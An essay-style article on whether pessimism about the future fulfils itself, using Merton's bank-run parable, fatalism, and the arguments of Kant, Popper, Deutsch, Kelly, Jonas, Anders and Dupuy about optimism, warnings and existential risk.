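# Is pessimism about the future self-fulfilling?

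## What it means for pessimism to fulfil itself

In its simplest form, the claim that pessimism about the future fulfils itself is that people who expect a catastrophe do not build what would prevent it, which makes the catastrophe more likely. For example, the people of a river town might be convinced that a flood will one day wash it away. They do not vote money for a levee because building one in a doomed town seems wasteful, so the town is unprotected when the river rises some years later.

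Writers on technology accuse people who warn of disaster of making it more likely, and in recent years they have made this charge about artificial intelligence in particular. The people who warn reply that warnings are how anyone avoids a disaster, as when a town builds levees because someone warned of floods. Others think both sides give the forecast too much importance, since a person can work hard for a good outcome without thinking it likely. Everyday talk of optimism and pessimism obscures this point because it doesn't distinguish a forecast from a stance. A forecast is a belief about how likely a good or bad outcome is, while a stance is a readiness to work for a good outcome, which a person can have whether the forecast is hopeful or bleak.

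### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and explained it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound and can quickly turn a large part of its resources into cash. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour hurry to take out their savings, and others see the growing queues and come to believe it too. Since no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, the bank fails.

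Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a new way, which then makes the false belief come true. Millingville's depositors were wrong about their bank on Wednesday morning, but their run on it had made them right by Thursday night. The belief has to start out false, because if the bank had already been insolvent, the run would only have hastened its failure. Merton also noticed that the error is hard to catch afterwards, because whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that he was right from the beginning.

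It is hard to show that a forecast about the whole future was false when it was made. An audit could have checked whether the Last National Bank was sound before the run, but there is no such check for the statement that civilisation has a 40 percent chance of ending in disaster. The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this problem by requiring only that the belief be "false or arbitrary". By arbitrary he means that a different belief would have created a different reality. His example is a line of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. Whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand may have no answer, but one can still ask whether it would have gone home if the police had held off. For the river town, the question is whether the same people, with the same river and the same money but a brighter forecast, would have built the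 levee.

It can be hard to tell whether a belief caused the outcome it predicted. Merton, writing mainly about racial discrimination, argued that white Americans who believed Black Americans to be inferior denied them money for schools and then cited the poor results as evidence. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear. If so, changing the belief alone would not have got the schools their money. Pessimism may also be a rationalisation. A town council that calls a flood unstoppable may simply not want to raise taxes, in which case a more optimistic forecast would not change its decision.

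A second difficulty is that beliefs often follow the facts. Depositors sometimes run on a bank because they have noticed that it is insolvent, and from outside this looks much like a run that makes a sound bank fail. Biggs reviewed work by economic historians who compared banks that survived the 1930s with banks that failed, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, where he places Merton's parable. The failed banks had differed from the survivors before any panic began. Runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a while, but Biggs found scant evidence that they often destroyed solvent ones. The standard illustration of self-fulfilling pessimism may therefore seldom have happened in its pure form, and the fact that bad outcomes followed pessimism is weak evidence that pessimism caused them.

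People today usually call pessimism self-fulfilling when it changes behaviour in a way that makes the feared outcome more likely, whether or not the belief was false to begin with. Merton's definition is stricter because it requires the belief to start out false. Under the looser definition, an accurate forecast can partly fulfil itself. Suppose a town's true chance of ruin is 50 percent, but people become discouraged when they hear the figure, and the chance rises to 70 percent. A forecaster who expected this and announced 70 percent from the start would have been accurate, but also partly responsible for the increase.

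### Warnings that defeat themselves

In a footnote, Merton described the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which fails to come true because it changes what people do. When the prediction is of harm, a plainer name is a self-defeating warning. One example, from the economics website Econlib, is the twentieth-century warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation. In that account, the warnings helped to spur breakthroughs in farming that have since made the starvation unlikely. The warnings may have mattered less than this implies, since farmers and seed companies had reasons of their own to want better harvests.

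A prediction of disaster can help cause the disaster or prevent it, depending on what the people who hear it can do. Telling a crowd of depositors that their bank is about to fail starts a run, but telling an official with the money and authority to guarantee the deposits may prevent one. Merton drew much the same lesson from the history of American banking. He reported that an average of 635 banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government set up federal deposit insurance and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. These figures do not isolate the effect of insurance, because the other laws came in alongside it and the economy changed too. Biggs cites an estimate that insurance schemes in some states halved the suspensions due to runs in the 1920s, but runs accounted for a small proportion of all suspensions.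 Merton had little faith in educating people out of their fears. He argued that deposit insurance worked because it removed the grounds for panic, and that people could make changes of this kind only if they first rejected what he called "social fatalism".

Self-fulfilling beliefs and self-defeating warnings also distort the historical record in opposite directions. A person looks wise when their belief fulfils itself, but if they give a warning that prevents a famine, they look like a crank because the famine never came. A successful warning is then hard to tell from a false alarm.

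### Four things people mean by pessimism

"Pessimism" can mean four things, and whether it gives anyone a reason to stop trying depends on which one is meant. Suppose the town asks an engineer for the chance of a ruinous flood if nobody builds a levee, and the chance if the town builds the best levee it can. These are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities of an outcome given a stated policy or level of effort. The figures below are made up.

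| What "pessimism" refers to | Chance of ruin without a levee | Chance of ruin with a levee | Is there a reason to give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low forecast if nobody acts | 80% | 10% | No. This is the best reason to build. |
| A low forecast even with full effort | 80% | 60% | Not unless the levee costs more than a 20-point cut in the risk is worth. |
| Fatalism | 80% | 80% | Yes, as far as the levee goes. |
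| A gloomy mood | Any | Any | No, though the mood may sap people's energy. |

Of four hypothetical engineers, three would tell a newspaper that there is an 80 percent chance of ruin if the town does nothing, but they would give the council quite different advice. To decide on the levee, the council needs to know how much it would reduce the chance of ruin. A single headline figure doesn't show that reduction or the forecaster's guess about how hard the town will try.

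Fatalism is the belief that no available action will change the outcome. In everyday speech the word often means resignation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, philosophers usually mean the view that we cannot do anything other than what we actually do. The philosopher Edward Craig describes another version, in which human choice and action do not influence future events. In *Fatalism*, Craig (1998) calls this version barely coherent on the face of it and thinks it invites the verdict that fatalism just expresses resigned acceptance.

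In *Brennan Chapter 16*, a set of university notes on the Stoics, Bailly presents the ancient "lazy" argument for giving up, using the example of a sick person deciding whether to call a doctor. Either you are fated to recover or you are fated not to. Your fate will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is superfluous. Opponents used this argument against the Stoics, who believed that everything is determined, and it applies just as well to any other effort. The weak step is "whether or not you call a doctor", because even if your recovery is already settled, the doctor's visit may be what brings it about.

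Not every fatalist makes that mistake. Someone who has studied the river and concluded that no levee the town can afford would hold is making an empirical claim, and he could be right. Fatalists can also be optimistic. A man who is certain that the flood will miss the town, whether or not it has a levee, has as little reason to build one as his despairing neighbour. His inaction is complacency, meaning low effort that comes from expecting a good outcome anyway.

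Giving up follows logically from fatalism, but not from being miserable or from predicting that things will go badly if nobody acts. It can also follow from predicting that even full effort will probably fail, if trying would improve the chance of success too little to justify the effort. People may still move from one of these attitudes to another. They can easily hear "we will probably fail even if we try" as "there is no point in trying", and if pessimism does fulfil itself in practice, this is a likely way for it to happen.

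### The links in the chain

For pessimism to help bring about the disaster it predicts, four things have to be true together:

1. The dark belief spreads to the people whose effort counts.
2. Holding the belief lowers their effort.
3. The effort would have made a difference.
4. Nobody else makes up the loss.

If any one of these is false, pessimism may still make people unhappy, but it does not flood the town.

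Pessimism in books and newspapers may not reach the people who would do the work. The despair of someone who has no vote on the levee and wouldn't help build it does the town little harm. The cause of the belief also matters. Some writers credit great economic and scientific progress to a culture that believed in progress. Their critics can answer that people believed in progress because they could see it happening, just as depositors sometimes withdraw their money because the bank really is insolvent.

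Most of the disagreement is about effort. People who praise fear and warning say that pessimism raises effort, while those who advise working hopefully whatever the odds say that effort need not depend on the forecast at all. Researchers use numerical models to work out when a darker forecast weakens the reason to act, which bears on what people should do. What people actually do is a separate question, which psychologists can study with experiments and surveys. Pessimism may also fulfil itself without anyone giving up, by making people work harder at the wrong thing. In Merton's example, two nations are convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stocks of weapons grow, and the expectation helps to produce the war.

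Whether the effort would have made a difference depends more on rivers and levees than on psychology. If no levee would have held, the town lost nothing by despairing and may have saved some money. The claim that optimism built the modern world likewise depends on the extra effort having produced something. The same question arises in the dispute over AI, where people disagree about whether more work on safety would make the technology safe.

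Pessimism fulfils itself only if the behaviour it causes changes the outcome, and this step is the easiest to forget. When one engineer quits in despair, the town may hire another. When one company decides that a technology is too dangerous to build, a rival may build it. Pessimism can therefore make somebody stop without changing the outcome.

Some people have recently worried that training AI systems on stories about dangerous AI leads the systems to behave as the stories describe. Pessimism would then fulfil itself through the training text, even if nobody reduced their effort.

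### When there is only one try

The stakes of the claim are highest when the feared outcome is the end of everything people might have hoped for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named such dangers existential risks. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential if it could cause the premature extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently ruin that life's chances of developing well. The second condition covers, for instance, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. The definition includes the word "premature" because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will go extinct at some point anyway, if only with the heat death of the universe, so extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe.

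Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for the total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the matter, and that these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgment. Humanity's long survival is some comfort about asteroids and volcanoes, but much less about the new dangers that people are creating, because we have no record of surviving them.

Thousands of American banks failed, which hurt their depositors but allowed others to study why banks fail. Merton could compare decades, historians could compare the banks that failed with those that survived, and Congress could pass a law after the fact. Bostrom points out that watching what happens, limiting the damage and then improving the safeguards does not work when there is no opportunity to learn from failure. Precautions have to be good enough the first time. There is also only one human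 future, so nobody can rerun it with more optimistic people to see whether pessimism changed the outcome.

Events can't settle a forecast of human extinction in the usual way. Bostrom remarked in his original paper on the subject, *Existential Risks*, that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since he could not collect if he won. If humanity survives the century, that will not by itself show whether the pessimists were wrong, their warnings worked, or people were lucky. If humanity does not survive, nobody may be left to ask whether despair was to blame.

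Irreversibility also makes it harder to say how a sensible person should respond to a frightening rumour. Biggs explains bank runs partly by the fact that a depositor who withdraws needlessly loses very little, while one who waits may lose everything, so it is rational to run on weak evidence. The imbalance is even greater when the possible loss is an irreversible catastrophe, which seems to strengthen the case for heeding warnings early, but acting on a warning can also cause the harm, as when depositors' withdrawals break the bank. Bostrom saw a similar danger in efforts to prevent existential risks. He warned that talk of speculative threats could serve as an excuse for aggression or for oppressive security bureaucracies, and that clumsy attempts at foresight could increase the total risk.

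Who can make up for lost effort depends on the danger. Bostrom gives an asteroid as an example of a risk that one country could handle alone, since any state with a space industry could build a defence for the whole planet. Despair in one such country would matter little if another went ahead. But avoiding an arms race or giving up a dangerous line of research may need every state to take part, and a single defector could undo the work of the rest. Replacements may also be slow to appear, because most of the benefit of making the world safer goes to people other than those who do the work, including people not yet born, who cannot pay for it.

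## The case that pessimism keeps good futures from being built

Writers who blame pessimism for bad futures argue that people who stop expecting good things also stop making them. Their case rests on the difference between a flood, which can happen without anyone wanting it, and a levee, which people build only if they want it and think it might hold. Many who argue this way today write about technology, but the suspicion that people who predict decline help cause it is more than two hundred years old.

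### Kant on prophets, Popper on duty

In *Pathologien der Vernunft*, a book of essays on critical theory, Honneth (2007) recounts how Immanuel Kant's *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798) made fun of the prophets, politicians and clergymen who presumed to foretell a decay of morals or political life. Kant thought their prophecies fulfilled themselves because their own misdeeds had done much to produce the decline.

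This charge is about conduct. Suppose a minister declares that the common people will never be fit for freedom, and therefore rules them by force. He may well end up with the sullen, unruly subjects he expected, but ruling that way would have been just as likely to produce them if he had kept his forecast to himself. Nobody here loses heart and stops trying. Honneth describes Kant as attacking a view of history that gave ordinary people no credit for being able to improve, saw everything as in decline, and so let rulers escape blame for their own atrocities.

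Kant came closer to the modern argument in two essays of the 1790s. Honneth reconstructs his reasoning roughly as follows. Someone who accepts a moral duty has to believe that people can achieve what it demands, or she has failed before she starts. She must also suppose that everyone else who takes morality seriously believes this, including people long dead and people not yet born. She therefore cannot think that all the earlier efforts achieved nothing, so she has to see history as progress that never quite stops.

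The first step is hard to deny, and it rules out fatalism for anyone who accepts such a duty. But the conclusion goes much further. A nurse in a long war can dress wounds without believing that wars are becoming rarer. Honneth notes that the argument applies only to people who have already adopted the moral point of view. He adds that Kant seems to have trusted it so little that he supported it with another idea, that we may read history as if nature had a purpose for us.

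Kant also looked for evidence. In *The Contest of Faculties* (another English title for the same work), he claimed that an event of his own time, the French Revolution, proved humanity's moral tendency. The open sympathy of the people watching impressed him more than the great deeds or crimes of those taking part. That sympathy shows at most that onlookers can recognise a good cause.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper wrote in *The Myth of the Framework* that "it is our duty to remain optimists" (quoted in Quote Differ's *David Deutsch misquotes Karl Popper's The Myth of the Framework*). He reasoned that the future is open and everyone helps to shape it by what they do, so our duty is "not to prophesy evil but, rather, to fight for a better world".

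Popper's duty of optimism was a stance he held alongside a fairly grim view of the world. In *All Life is Problem Solving*, Popper (1999) complained that so many dreadful weapons had never before been in so many irresponsible hands. He agreed with the historian H. A. L. Fisher that progress is a plain historical fact but "not a law of nature", and that one generation can lose the ground another has gained. He thought people had lost ground on peace and had to win it back, and that the only alternative to a lawful peace between states was annihilation. His remark about annihilation sounds a good deal like prophesying evil, and it is compatible with his duty of optimism only because it is conditional. He was saying what would happen if people failed to act, in order to get them to act.

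In a 1972 radio talk, Popper described learning, from the amoeba to Einstein, as a sequence in which a problem arises, the learner tries solutions, and the failed ones are eliminated. Since most attempts are wrong, learning requires many of them. An animal whose expectations fail too often "caves in", he said, and perishes. If this is right, pessimism could harm a society simply by reducing the number of things people try.

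### Deutsch's principle of optimism

The physicist David Deutsch, who quotes Popper's passage on the duty of optimism, went further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His "principle of optimism" is that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. He argues that if the laws of nature don't forbid a change to the world, the only thing that can stop people from making it is not knowing how. No law of nature forbids curing a disease or holding back a river, so where the disease or the flooding persists, people lack knowledge that they could in principle create.

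Deutsch's principle of optimism is a claim about what people can achieve given the right knowledge. Despite its name, it does not predict that they will get that knowledge in time. The principle was true during the plague of the fourteenth century, since no law of nature prevented people from making antibiotics. Knowing how to make them would have saved a great many people, but nobody acquired that knowledge for another six hundred years.

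The same distinction limits how much the principle can help the river town. The principle counts against the fatalist view that floods are an unavoidable part of human life. But the council would still need a study of the river to learn how much a levee would reduce the risk.

An obvious objection is that some evils persist although everyone knows how to end them. A landlord who could mend a roof but won't doesn't lack technical knowledge. A defender of Deutsch can reply that the society lacks moral or political knowledge, such as how to design laws that make landlords do repairs. This may be right, but it uses "knowledge" so broadly that it is hard to imagine an evil that would count against the principle.

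Deutsch concludes from this that holding back new knowledge for fear of its dangers is itself dangerous, because a civilisation may need that knowledge to survive its next crisis. He calls avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism". He is equally critical of "blind optimism", or going ahead as though nothing bad could happen. But new knowledge also creates new dangers, and his principle alone is not enough to decide which discoveries to make first.

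### Kelly's three arguments, and his one percent

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer long associated with *Wired*, makes the most direct causal claim: "Over the long term, the future is decided by optimists". This motto appears at the top of *Articles*, a list of his published pieces that includes "The Case for Optimism", published by Warp News in August 2021. Three of Kelly's arguments are most relevant here.

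He argues first that complicated good things rarely arise by accident. An airliner flies only if thousands of parts work together, and random tinkering will almost never produce that arrangement. Somebody has to picture the aircraft and think it possible before it exists, whereas a single loose bolt may be enough to wreck it. The argument is good, but it requires only a narrow belief. An engineer must think her aircraft can fly, though she can still expect the airline to go bankrupt and the century to end badly. And if one loose bolt can bring the aircraft down, it is worth paying somebody to look for loose bolts.

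Kelly also argues that cooperation needs trust, and that trusting strangers is a kind of optimism about them. An example with made-up numbers shows how distrust can be self-fulfilling. Two towns share a river, and a levee will protect them only if both pay for it. The levee is worth 10 to each town and costs each of them 4. If only one town pays, its money is wasted, so it makes sense for a town to pay only if it thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to pay. If each thinks the chance is 30 percent, neither pays, the flood comes, and both feel they were right about their neighbours.

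The two towns, however, lack confidence in each other. Pessimism about the river has a different effect, because a town that is more afraid of the flood will value the levee more. At a value of 20, it would pay even if it thought the other town had only a little more than a 20 percent chance of paying. The towns could also sign a contract, which would replace trust without making anyone more hopeful.

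Kelly's remaining argument is that long projects need belief in a future. People don't plant orchards for grandchildren they think will never live to pick the fruit. If the chance of a ruinous disaster is 1 percent a year, a project that pays off only after 30 years has about a 74 percent chance of lasting that long. At 5 percent a year, its chance falls to about 21 percent. People who believe the risk is 5 percent will start fewer such projects, and they are right to if that figure is accurate. The exception is a project that would itself lower the yearly risk, such as a levee, which a pessimistic forecast may give people more reason to build.

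Kelly (2007), in *That We Will Embrace the Reality of Progress*, reckoned that the world's new solutions only slightly outweigh its new problems, but that this margin is enough because it compounds. He argued that people make progress if they create 1 percent more than they destroy each year. At that rate, the total grows to about 2.7 times its original size in a century. Kelly did not use the figure to argue that pessimism is dangerous, but it would suit that argument. If people create 101 units for every 100 they destroy, a 1 percent fall in what they create wipes out the surplus, so even mild discouragement could matter a great deal.

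Kelly conceded that the only evidence for the 1 percent surplus of good over harm is how people behave. He pointed to the million people a day who, by his count, leave the countryside for cities, including slums, when they could walk back to their villages. This is decent evidence that migrants expect more choices for themselves, but weak evidence about the balance of good and harm for the whole planet, since a migrant can gain from a move while the city's smoke harms somebody else. A 1 percent rise in destruction would also wipe out the surplus, so by this arithmetic preventing harm is as valuable as creating good. And compounding offers no protection against an existential catastrophe, which would erase even a century of steady gains.

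### Having a plan and having a target

Optimists can do as little as fatalists if they expect somebody else to make the future good. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, made this point in *Zero to One* (2014), his book with Blake Masters on start-up companies. A definite optimist, in his terms, expects a better future because he has a plan for making it. An indefinite optimist expects a better future without knowing how it will come about, so he keeps his options open, spreads his money over many investments and waits. Thiel thought that Americans had been definite optimists in the age of the moon landings and had become indefinite ones from the 1980s. He worried that a society that counts on progress without planning it will eventually stop making any.

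Thiel's attack on indefinite optimism, which is close to complacency, complicates the case against pessimism. He also allows for definite pessimists, who expect a bleak future and prepare for it. A town that expects the river to flood it and carefully plans to move everyone uphill will fare better than a cheerful town with no plan. Thiel did not want people to be gloomy, but the plan explains most of the difference between these two towns, and expecting a better future would not produce one.

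A plan needs a goal, but people who study existential risk have mostly written about what to avoid. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed existential hope as a counterpart. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most of the future's expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. The blog post *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* explains that they wanted the definition to also cover situations from which humanity still has a tiny chance of escape.

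Suppose the best future is worth 100, every other future is worth nothing, and people have a 50 percent chance of the best one. The expected value is 50. If a tyranny takes over and cuts that chance to 5 percent, the expected value falls to 5. That loss makes the takeover an existential catastrophe, even if nobody has died yet. Conversely, an event that raises the chance from 5 percent to 50 multiplies the expected value by ten. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn to the good, and they call the chance of something that good "existential hope".

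Someone with a bleak view of where things stand can still see a great deal of existential hope, provided she thinks a large improvement is possible. In the example, people who start with an 80 percent chance of the best future can improve their prospects by a quarter at most, while people who start at 5 percent could improve theirs twentyfold.

In *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) suggested that people already trying to reduce existential risk could name particular good outcomes and work towards them. His possible goals included governments that plan further ahead and a shift in society's values. He posed the idea as a question and admitted that the benefit of better government might be lower existential risk later. In that case, much of the work would be the same whether people described it as increasing hope or reducing risk. The case for naming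 good outcomes is strongest where a list of dangers would leave something out. For example, if a society avoided every catastrophe but settled for a mediocre future, such a list would not show what it had missed.

### The argument in premises

These writers do not all defend the same thesis, but their claims fit together into one argument:

1. The best futures depend on complicated things that people have to build on purpose.
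2. People give years to building such things only if they think the work can succeed and that enough others will do their part.
3. Gloom about the future weakens those beliefs in the people who could do the building.
4. When those people hold back, too few others take their place.
5. What they would have built would have made the future better.

If all five are true, widespread pessimism makes good futures less likely.

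People mostly have to build good things on purpose, though no one designed the English language or planned the world's markets. Both grew out of countless small attempts by people with other aims. Those people still had to make the attempts, so these exceptions weaken the argument only slightly.

The second premise's claim about motives is too strong. People also build for wages, on orders or out of fear. A bricklayer working on a levee has to believe he will be paid, but he doesn't need an opinion on whether the levee will hold. Belief matters more for the people who propose the levee and those who vote to fund it. Even they may support a project that will probably fail if the stakes are high enough, just as a patient may try a drug that probably won't work.

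The case depends mostly on the claim that general gloom weakens belief in particular projects. Such gloom is common. Routledge (2025), in *Want a more hopeful America?*, cites a poll in which nearly 80 percent of Americans did not expect their children's generation to have a better life than their own. Routledge, a researcher who runs the Human Flourishing Lab, argues that "building a better future starts with envisioning a better future". He answers the objection that optimism breeds complacency by citing behavioural research that links hope to motivation and civic activity, a link psychologists have tested in several ways.

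In Routledge's own survey of more than 2,000 American adults, from January 2025, 73 percent of those who thought life was better than it had been 50 years earlier expected it to be better still in another 50 years, compared with 33 percent of everyone else. Routledge concludes that teaching people about past progress could make them more hopeful. It might, but the survey shows only that the two beliefs occur together, and an optimistic temperament or a comfortable income could produce both. Its questions were also about life in general, and an engineer who expects her country to decline may still be confident that her own bridge will stand. To support the argument, a survey would have to show that people who are pessimistic in general also rate their own chances lower and do less as a result.

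Someone who gives up out of pessimism is easy to replace when a hundred qualified people apply for every post, but not when an idea needs a rare person who is willing to look foolish for ten years.

Admirers of optimism often support the argument with the lives of inventors and founders who believed when others doubted. This evidence is skewed because people remember the optimists who succeeded and forget those who failed. Suppose 900 optimists and 100 doubters each attempt something bold, and one in a hundred of each group succeeds. If history books record only the successes, they will contain nine optimists and one doubter. A reader could conclude that optimism helps people succeed, although in this example it made no difference. Popper wrote that Galileo, Kepler and Newton toiled through long disappointment and that it "could so easily have turned out otherwise". It presumably did for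 others who worked as hard and are now little known.

Kelly's side can reasonably reply that optimism perhaps makes more people try without improving anyone's odds, and that on Popper's account of learning, a success normally takes many failures. This rescues the argument if those 900 people tried because they were optimists, but the harm done by the 891 failures still has to be counted. The successes may well justify that harm when a failure ruins only the founder and a few investors, but projects whose failure would harm everyone are different. Economic historians such as Joel Mokyr, who have studied whether belief in progress came before the progress, mostly had failures of the more limited kind to examine.

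The last premise, that what optimists build makes the future better, is the easiest to take for granted, but a vision can keep people working on the wrong thing for decades. According to Popper, Galileo believed deeply that circular motion was natural. Kepler began with the same belief and the same passion for harmony in the heavens, and gave up the belief only after a long struggle with his own mistakes. Popper attributed Kepler's success to modesty and thought him the least dogmatic of the great astronomers.

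Thiel's advice makes this danger worse. A definite optimist stakes everything on one plan and so has a strong reason to ignore bad news about it, while someone who spreads small bets over many ideas loses little when one of them is wrong. The danger also applies to goals as large as Cotton-Barratt's shift in a society's values, because a successful push towards the wrong values might be very hard to reverse. Popper's own account of learning requires people to eliminate bad solutions as well as propose new ones, and the people best placed to find the flaw in a plan are often those who expect it to fail.

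## The case that fear and warnings prevent disasters

Defenders of fear argue that nobody will check a levee for cracks unless somebody expects it to fail. In *Deadly Optimism, Useful Pessimism* (2022), the Post Carbon Institute, an environmental think tank, argues that decades of excessive optimism helped drive the growth that damaged the environment. People who recommend fear as a remedy for such complacency deny that a pessimistic forecast must reduce effort. They think people usually act against a danger because it frightens them, so a society that ridicules those who predict disaster loses warnings that could prompt it to act.

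### Jonas and the bad prognosis

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known defence of this view in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued for a "heuristics of fear", which means using fear to find things out. He thought people often discover what they value by imagining its loss. For example, a woman who could not define human dignity may still recoil from a drug that would keep a whole population docile, and she learns from her reaction what she wants to protect.

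According to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), Jonas thought people readily feared nuclear war because anyone can imagine dying in one. He worried more about the slow damage from rising production, consumption and population, much of which would fall on people not yet born. Since nobody alive will share their fate, fear for them, unlike panic, has to be cultivated. Jonas held that people have a duty to imagine what might happen to future generations and a second duty to let themselves be frightened by the thought.

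He also proposed that when a technology might ruin humanity's future, decision-makers should give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss, because the stakes are high and people are bad at predicting the effects of their technology. This rule rests on the principle that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity or with what makes people human.

Repeated gambles show why a person might want such a principle. Suppose a new technology has a 99 percent chance of doubling the value of the future and a 1 percent chance of ending it. On average the gamble turns 100 units of value into 198, so anyone who goes by expected value should accept it and the next one too. After 69 such gambles, the chance that humanity still exists is about 50 percent. After 500, it is below 1 percent. The average keeps growing only because of the rare case in which every gamble succeeds.

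Jonas's rule is about how much weight to give a bad forecast, not how likely it is to come true. Someone who follows the rule can think disaster quite unlikely and still refuse to risk it, so she need not be a pessimist in the sense of expecting things to go badly.

The principle is harder to defend. Jonas called it an axiom, and Dinneen points to an endnote in which he admitted that a related axiom, about the value of purpose in nature, "exploits a spontaneous preference". This may not matter much, since most people share a preference for humanity's survival. A bigger problem is that refusing a technology can also be a gamble. If a town could be ruined either by a badly built dam or by having no dam, a rule against ever gambling with the town forbids both choices. The town council then has to compare the two risks using the uncertain predictions that Jonas distrusted. His rule works best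 when waiting is safe and people can reverse the decision to wait.

### Anders, who wrote in order to be wrong

Jonas hoped to become a "Cassandra in reverse", according to a summary of his symposium paper *The Heuristics of Fear*. In Greek myth, nobody believed Cassandra's prophecies, and they came true. Jonas wanted people to believe his predictions so that the predictions would not come true.

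Günther Anders, a philosopher who had studied alongside Jonas, spent much of his life trying to do this with nuclear weapons. Costello (2014) quotes him in *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*: "I have published these words in order to keep them from becoming true." Anders thought that people were too calm because they could build things whose effects they could not imagine. A person can picture one death and grieve over it, but hardly a hundred million. Dries and Walker (2023) explain in *Endzeitstimmungsbild* that he considered the nuclear danger too large for people to take in. In a passage quoted in *Transcendence of the Negative*, he said that people should force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger warrants.

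Anders often sounded like a fatalist, but he believed people could keep postponing their destruction. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, an essay published in English long after his death, Anders (2019) argued that people had lived in "end times" since 1945 because they would never lose the ability to destroy themselves. He hoped they would postpone the end forever, but he feared that each quiet year would persuade them the danger was over. He warned them that a catastrophe that had not happened yet could still happen.

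Years without a nuclear war are still some evidence about the risk of one. If the chance of nuclear war were 5 percent a year, the world would have had less than a 2 percent chance of getting through 80 years without one. At 1 percent a year, it would have had about a 45 percent chance. Eighty years without nuclear war would therefore be strong evidence against a 5 percent annual risk, but very weak evidence against a 1 percent risk, which is still frightening.

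It is hard to say what Anders's warnings achieved. Costello reports that most West Germans rejected nuclear arms in polls of the late 1950s, but the fear faded and no great disarmament followed. Dries and Walker think people stopped listening partly because the apocalypse did not come. Anders's 1972 collection on the nuclear threat sold slowly until a new edition appeared in 1981, two years after NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe. Frightening events seem to have led people to read the book at least as much as the book made people afraid. Protest, deterrence or luck could each explain why nuclear war has not happened.

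### Dupuy's paradox

Anders liked to retell the story of Noah, and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built a theory on his version. Dupuy recounts it in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that nobody believes in. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a mourner may wear, and goes into the city. People ask who has died. He tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

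Dupuy thinks that people usually fail to prevent catastrophes because they do not believe what they know. Scientists had publicized the dangers of global warming more than 25 years before he wrote, and he saw little result. He blames the way people ordinarily picture the future, as a tree with many branches. If disaster lies on only some of the branches, it does not seem real, and people trust that they will end up on another. He therefore proposes "enlightened catastrophism", also called enlightened doomsaying, in which people treat the disaster as part of a future that is already fixed. *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, Childs's review of Dupuy's book on the theory, describes this as an attempt to make doomsaying possible again.

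A successful warning makes its own prediction false. If Noah's neighbours believe that they will drown, they build the ark and live, so his prediction was wrong. If they foresee this, they have no reason to believe him, so they don't build the ark and they drown.

Dupuy himself describes the usual solution, which is to treat the warning as a conditional forecast. Radio traffic reports, for example, warn drivers of a jam partly so that they will take another road. Likewise, a forecast of "an 80 percent chance of ruin without a levee" remains true after the river town builds the levee and stays dry.

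A warning can change people's behavior and still be accurate if the forecaster allows for its effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a town expecting no flood has an 80 percent chance of a ruinous one. For every 10 percentage points of risk the townspeople believe in, they do enough work on the levee to lower the actual chance by 6 points. If an engineer tells them the chance is 80 percent and they believe her, their work lowers it to 32 percent, and she looks like an alarmist. If she tells them 50 percent, their work lowers it to 50 percent, and her forecast is accurate. Any other forecast they believed, including one of certain ruin, would be inaccurate once they had acted on it.

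Dupuy wants more than conditional warnings because he thinks they leave people unmoved. He proposes a picture of time that he calls "projected time". According to *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), he requires such a picture to be consistent and useful, but he doesn't require it to be true. In projected time, people treat one future moment as fixed and react to it, and their reactions help to bring that moment about. The catastrophe itself cannot be the fixed moment, because an event cannot be both fated and avoided, and because people who think it is fated may do nothing.

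Dupuy therefore fixes a date after the catastrophe. In a simple version, Noah says on Monday that the flood will necessarily have come by Friday, without saying which day it will come. For Dupuy, the truth of a statement about what is necessary depends on when someone makes it. Noah's statement can then be true on Monday and become false if Friday arrives without a flood.

This may be consistent, but it does not give Dupuy what he needs. A neighbour who understands the scheme knows on Monday that Friday may be dry if she works, so she believes the flood is avoidable, just as she would after an ordinary warning. A neighbour who does not understand it thinks the flood is certain and has a fatalist's reason to stay at home. The carpenter is plainly like the first neighbour, because he comes to help so that the prophecy "may become false".

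*Diabolical Diagramming* also raises a political objection. Dupuy's theory depends on people coordinating around a shared picture of the future, but companies that profit from fossil fuels have little reason to take part, and anyone who notices this may become discouraged. Dupuy concedes that his theory is not a blueprint for political action.

A simpler version is coherent. The catastrophe will certainly come one day, but people can keep postponing it, much as Anders thought. This gives them a reason to stay alert, but only because the date depends on what they do, so the forecast is again conditional. Noah's ashes may also have worked without any theory of time, by making people feel a loss they already knew about. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on whether frightening messages have this effect.

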